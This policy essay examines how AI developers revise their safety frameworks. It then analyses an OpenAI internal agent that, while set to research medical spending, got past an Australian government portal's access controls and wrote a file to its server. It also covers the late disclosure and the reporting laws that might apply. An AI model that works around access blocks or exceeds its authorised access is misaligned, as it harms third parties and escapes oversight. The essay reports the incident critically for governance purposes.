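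The entry for version 1.1 attributes the new tiers to evolving threat models and capability assessments, but it does not give the old and new tiers or show which way any of them moved. Readers cannot compare the texts, because Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them by the time Zhu collected the documents. These are versions of the framework that California enforces. Anyone checking what the company had promised in April 2026, for example, when contractors were using models without the bioweapon filters, would need a copy from somewhere else.

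By contrast, Anthropic keeps every version of its voluntary policy online, with marked-up copies for most revisions. The voluntary policy and the compliance framework can also differ for a time. The automated research threshold changed in the policy on 8 July and in the framework 16 days later.

### The developers' case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently at a certain level. The company later concluded that models at that level did not need those safeguards, so it made the threshold a trigger for further assessment instead. It had also promised comprehensive evaluations every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that its teams were rushing to finish tests instead of improving them. Keeping either rule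 would have taken staff time that could have gone to more serious risks.

Unrealistic promises also cause problems. If developers could never loosen a commitment, they would have a reason to make vague or weak ones from the start. Anthropic considered defining its future safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would go against the purpose of the policy.

These arguments support letting a company change a threshold, but not letting it do so without a clear record. A company can explain that a test turned out to be useless and still publish the old rule beside the new one. The argument about competition depends on the company's own assessment of its rivals, which is a weakness because the company gains commercially if that assessment favours going ahead.

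### Thresholds that tighten automatically

One way to limit this discretion is to make safeguards stricter when capabilities rise quickly. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes the idea from banking, where regulators can require banks to hold more capital during a credit boom. The proposal covers models that developers use internally. Each model receives a score for how much damage it could do if it went wrong:

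score = C × A × R,

where C is the effective computation used in training, A is how independently the model can act and R is how many people and systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry.

Suppose a model has C = 4 × 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1, for a score of 2 × 10^25. If the company connects it to four times as many systems, R rises to 0.4 and the score to 8 × 10^25, without any retraining. A higher score would require more testing and outside audits, or slower deployment. If scores across the leading companies rose quickly, a public coordinator would have to consider stricter requirements for all of them and explain its decision. A model that crossed a declared danger threshold could face tighter controls at once.

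The scheme addresses the problem of competition because a surge tightens the rules for rivals too. It is not fully automatic, since the coordinator keeps the final say over the general requirements. The scores are also easy to manipulate. Mehta compares this to banks choosing favourable assumptions to make their assets look safer, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits.

Because the scoring is relative, a model's score can also fall without the model becoming any less dangerous. If a competitor released an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the A of the model in the example could fall from 0.5 to 0.25, halving its score. A fixed scale would avoid this problem, which DeepMind's moving baseline shares. The scheme also needs an authority to run it, and Mehta acknowledges that the US agencies proposed for the role have no power to demand the reports.

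### A renewed safety case

Lee and colleagues propose that developers update a system's safety case whenever its design or test results change. An outside validator would check each new version, and a registry would store it so that overseers could trace changes. Their proposal concerns AI systems, but the same procedure could apply to a framework. If a developer raised a capability threshold, it would have to show again why models below the new threshold were safe enough without the stronger safeguards.

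This would test whether a change was justified as well as whether the company had described it. A registry outside the developer's control would also have kept the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. But the evidence may be hard to supply. Lee and colleagues note that many AI evaluations have no settled right answer and instead compare a system with an existing one that has not been formally certified. A developer could then argue that its new threshold is no worse than a competitor's, even if both are too high.

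Renewing the full case for every edit would also be wasteful. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its experience with three-month evaluations suggests that frequent deadlines can lead to shallow work. A better rule would require a renewed case only when a change raises a threshold, removes a safeguard or weakens the consequences of failing a test.

### A duty to list every change

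Zhu recommends the least demanding of these remedies, a duty to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. The developer could still weaken a commitment but would have to disclose that it had done so. In Meta's changelog, one line is enough to record that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

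Zhu would accept a redline, a copy with every edit marked, as meeting the duty, which seems too generous. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes across nine marked passages, and six other passages with minor edits. The redline showed all five material changes, but nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of them. In a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, nearly every line would be marked. A table of old and new wording would be more useful, with the redline as a check that the table is complete.

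The developer would still decide which changes were material, so it could leave some out. A regulator with both versions could catch omissions, and the AI Office already receives every update from signatories to the EU code. The AI Office could start by stating that a changelog that names only a general subject does not explain "how" a framework changed. California would probably need to amend SB 53, which now requires only a justification alongside the new text.

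Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its voluntary safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the dated wording of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One entry covers a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as the combined efforts of the company's reward programme. The entry gives the original text from February 2026, the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October and the date the company removed the goal from the roadmap. A capability threshold could have a similar entry, with the old wording, the new wording and the name of whoever approved the change.

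## An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health portal

Outsiders rely on AI developers to describe changes to their safety frameworks and to report incidents. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI told the agency 83 days later. The delay probably broke no reporting rule in California or Australia, but it is unclear whether it broke EU law.

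### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for figures on matters such as spending. (Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, dated the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

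In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said the agent met repeated blocks and looked for other ways to get the information. He said it retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI gave more detail in an email to Services Australia, saying the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

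OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access. Albanese gave a similar account on 24 September, while a forensic investigation was still under way with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. He later called the direct effects minor. Even so, an agent with write access to a server can do more damage than one with read access alone.

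Other government sites were affected too. OpenAI later named four agencies that its models had accessed in June, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

### The limits on the agent

The agent got past the portal's access controls. It was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Developers have a reason to test models without these safeguards, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests can hide what a model is able to do. But the filter also protects other people's computers, and this agent had access to the live internet.

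A developer that removes the usual safeguards therefore needs something in their place, such as a list of permitted sites or a monitor that can stop a run. METR tested the system that OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. It found that, when the tests began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI says the Medicare breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", so it may have happened in an unmonitored run.

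The agent's instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an analysis of an earlier security incident at a company that hosts AI models, discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that must produce figures and has no accepted way to report that they are unavailable has a reason to keep trying. An engineering specification could address this by requiring, for example, that an agent stop and refer the task to a person after a site has refused it access three times. OpenAI could test this requirement on dummy websites before letting the agent onto real ones.

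### Why the government heard only in September

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
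| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. Its staff found it after the Hugging Face incident, when they looked back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That search was worthwhile, but it also shows that no alarm had led OpenAI to the breach when it happened.

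The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI had the breach on record and could have warned Services Australia while still checking the details. When it published its analysis of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, it had still not told the agency about the portal. In early September, after researchers had revealed another incident, involving a German wiki, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define such standards.

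OpenAI eventually wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". An outside researcher might report a weakness in a website this way, but it was a poor way to tell a government that OpenAI's own software had already exploited the weakness. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox.

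The government then took nine days to pass news of the email to the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit a novel incident like this one. It also found OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

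### Which reporting duties applied

The table takes 12 August as the day OpenAI discovered the breach, although it may have known earlier.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Due date for OpenAI, if the rule applied | Was the breach covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The AI developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August | Probably not |
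| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | The AI developer, if it signed the code | 5 days after learning that its model was involved | 17 August | Unclear |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the personal data | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then notice as soon as practicable | None | No, on the evidence so far |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | The operator of the affected asset | 12 hours or 72 hours, depending on the impact | None | Probably not |
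| Australia's Cyber Security Act | A business that makes a ransom payment | 72 hours after the payment | None | No |

**California.** SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
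- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and came nowhere near the law's definition of a catastrophe, so the first three do not apply. The fourth concerns the developer's own controls, whereas the agent, according to the published facts, got past a government agency's controls. If OpenAI's logs showed that the agent had also hidden its actions from the company, OpenAI would have to consider whether this pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. Internal use would not exempt the agent, because the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model.

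Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading program files on an Australian statistics site does not obviously lead to any of these.

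The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for initial reports, depending on the harm. The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An agent's break-in at a government server is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, so the deadline arguably applied. OpenAI could answer that a breach with minor effects was not "serious", or that the code cannot extend a duty beyond the Act's definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, concluded that the code's deadlines did not cover the wiki incident. The Medicare case fits the code better if the wiki incident involved no comparable intrusion.

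Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the people affected and the privacy regulator when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm to a person is likely. As far as investigators could tell in September, the agent reached no personal information. If it had, any duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data, and not on OpenAI.

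The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has much shorter deadlines, but it also places the duty on whoever operates the damaged asset. Its list of critical assets includes power grids, ports and hospitals with intensive care units, but probably does not cover a portal for spending statistics. The Cyber Security Act of 2024 requires businesses to report ransom payments, but nobody demanded a ransom in this case.

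Australian law had therefore made the victims of cyberattacks, who usually discover them first, responsible for reporting them. In this case, the developer knew about the attack at least 29 days before the victim did. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety reports, with fixed deadlines, on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

### Does the AI Act cover a system still under test?

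Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a provider puts a product on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing like OpenAI's.

The Act's text supports them well. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. If OpenAI was running an unreleased model, these provisions suggest it had no duty under the Act to report what the model did. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory could hardly experiment if every prototype had to meet the rules for finished products.

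The opposing reading relies on the end of Article 2(8), which says the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that writes files to a government's server is plainly operating outside a laboratory. But Article 3(57) defines the phrase more narrowly, as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI was training or evaluating a model, and nobody has suggested that it was checking compliance with EU product rules.

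A better argument for coverage depends on where the model came from. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and including the provider's later work on it. If the agent ran on a further-trained version of a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU, OpenAI already had duties for that model, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. If the model was entirely new, the exemption is much harder to overcome. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, which make the final decision.

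The exemption also makes less sense for agents than for earlier software. A flawed prototype of a hiring tool harms nobody until an employer uses it, but an agent connected to the internet can harm strangers during its first test. A better rule would exempt a test only while the developer keeps its effects contained. Article 2(8) still requires excluded research to comply with other EU law, so developers remain subject to laws on hacking and data protection.

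### The Commission's questions

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report relayed by The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Reuters, which carried the news, noted that both had disclosed cases in which their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

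A formal investigation would force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption. The Commission could also demand the facts that the argument depends on, such as which model was running and whether an earlier version was already on sale. The Medicare breach may not be the best test of the law, because the victim was outside the EU and the breach took place in June, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, on 2 August. However, OpenAI's failure to report the breach continued after that date.

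### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defences, and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a recurrence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not attend.

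The most specific change concerns monitoring. OpenAI wrote in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If the monitors recognise such behaviour, OpenAI could detect a similar breach much sooner than the 54 days this one went unnoticed. But the capability threshold, which OpenAI chose and can change, deserves scrutiny because a weaker model can still break into a poorly protected website.

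### What Australia plans

On 10 November the government announced that it would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator to enforce the rules, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people.

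The government has also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal law reforms such as an offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Existing offences of unauthorised access generally require someone to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. Intent and knowledge are hard to prove when staff asked only for research on medical spending. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

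Under the proposed offence, a court would ask what the company did beforehand, so records of its limits, monitors and tests would become evidence. Developers would need guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for an agent with internet access.

The new reporting duty will need a definition of what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which would include the Medicare breach. But a definition that broad could produce too many reports. Suppose a company carries out 2 billion agent runs a year, and an agent tries to enter a system without permission in one run in 100,000 and succeeds in one run in 10 million. A duty to report every attempt would produce 20,000 reports a year, compared with 200 if only successes had to be reported. A regulator could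 read 200 reports and ask for monthly totals of the failed attempts.

"Rapidly" also needs a time limit and a starting point. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't address slow detection and could even reward a company for not looking. The law could require developers to monitor any agent that can reach outside systems, and could run the deadline from when a competent monitor should have noticed the breach. It should also give developers a contact they can reach at any hour.
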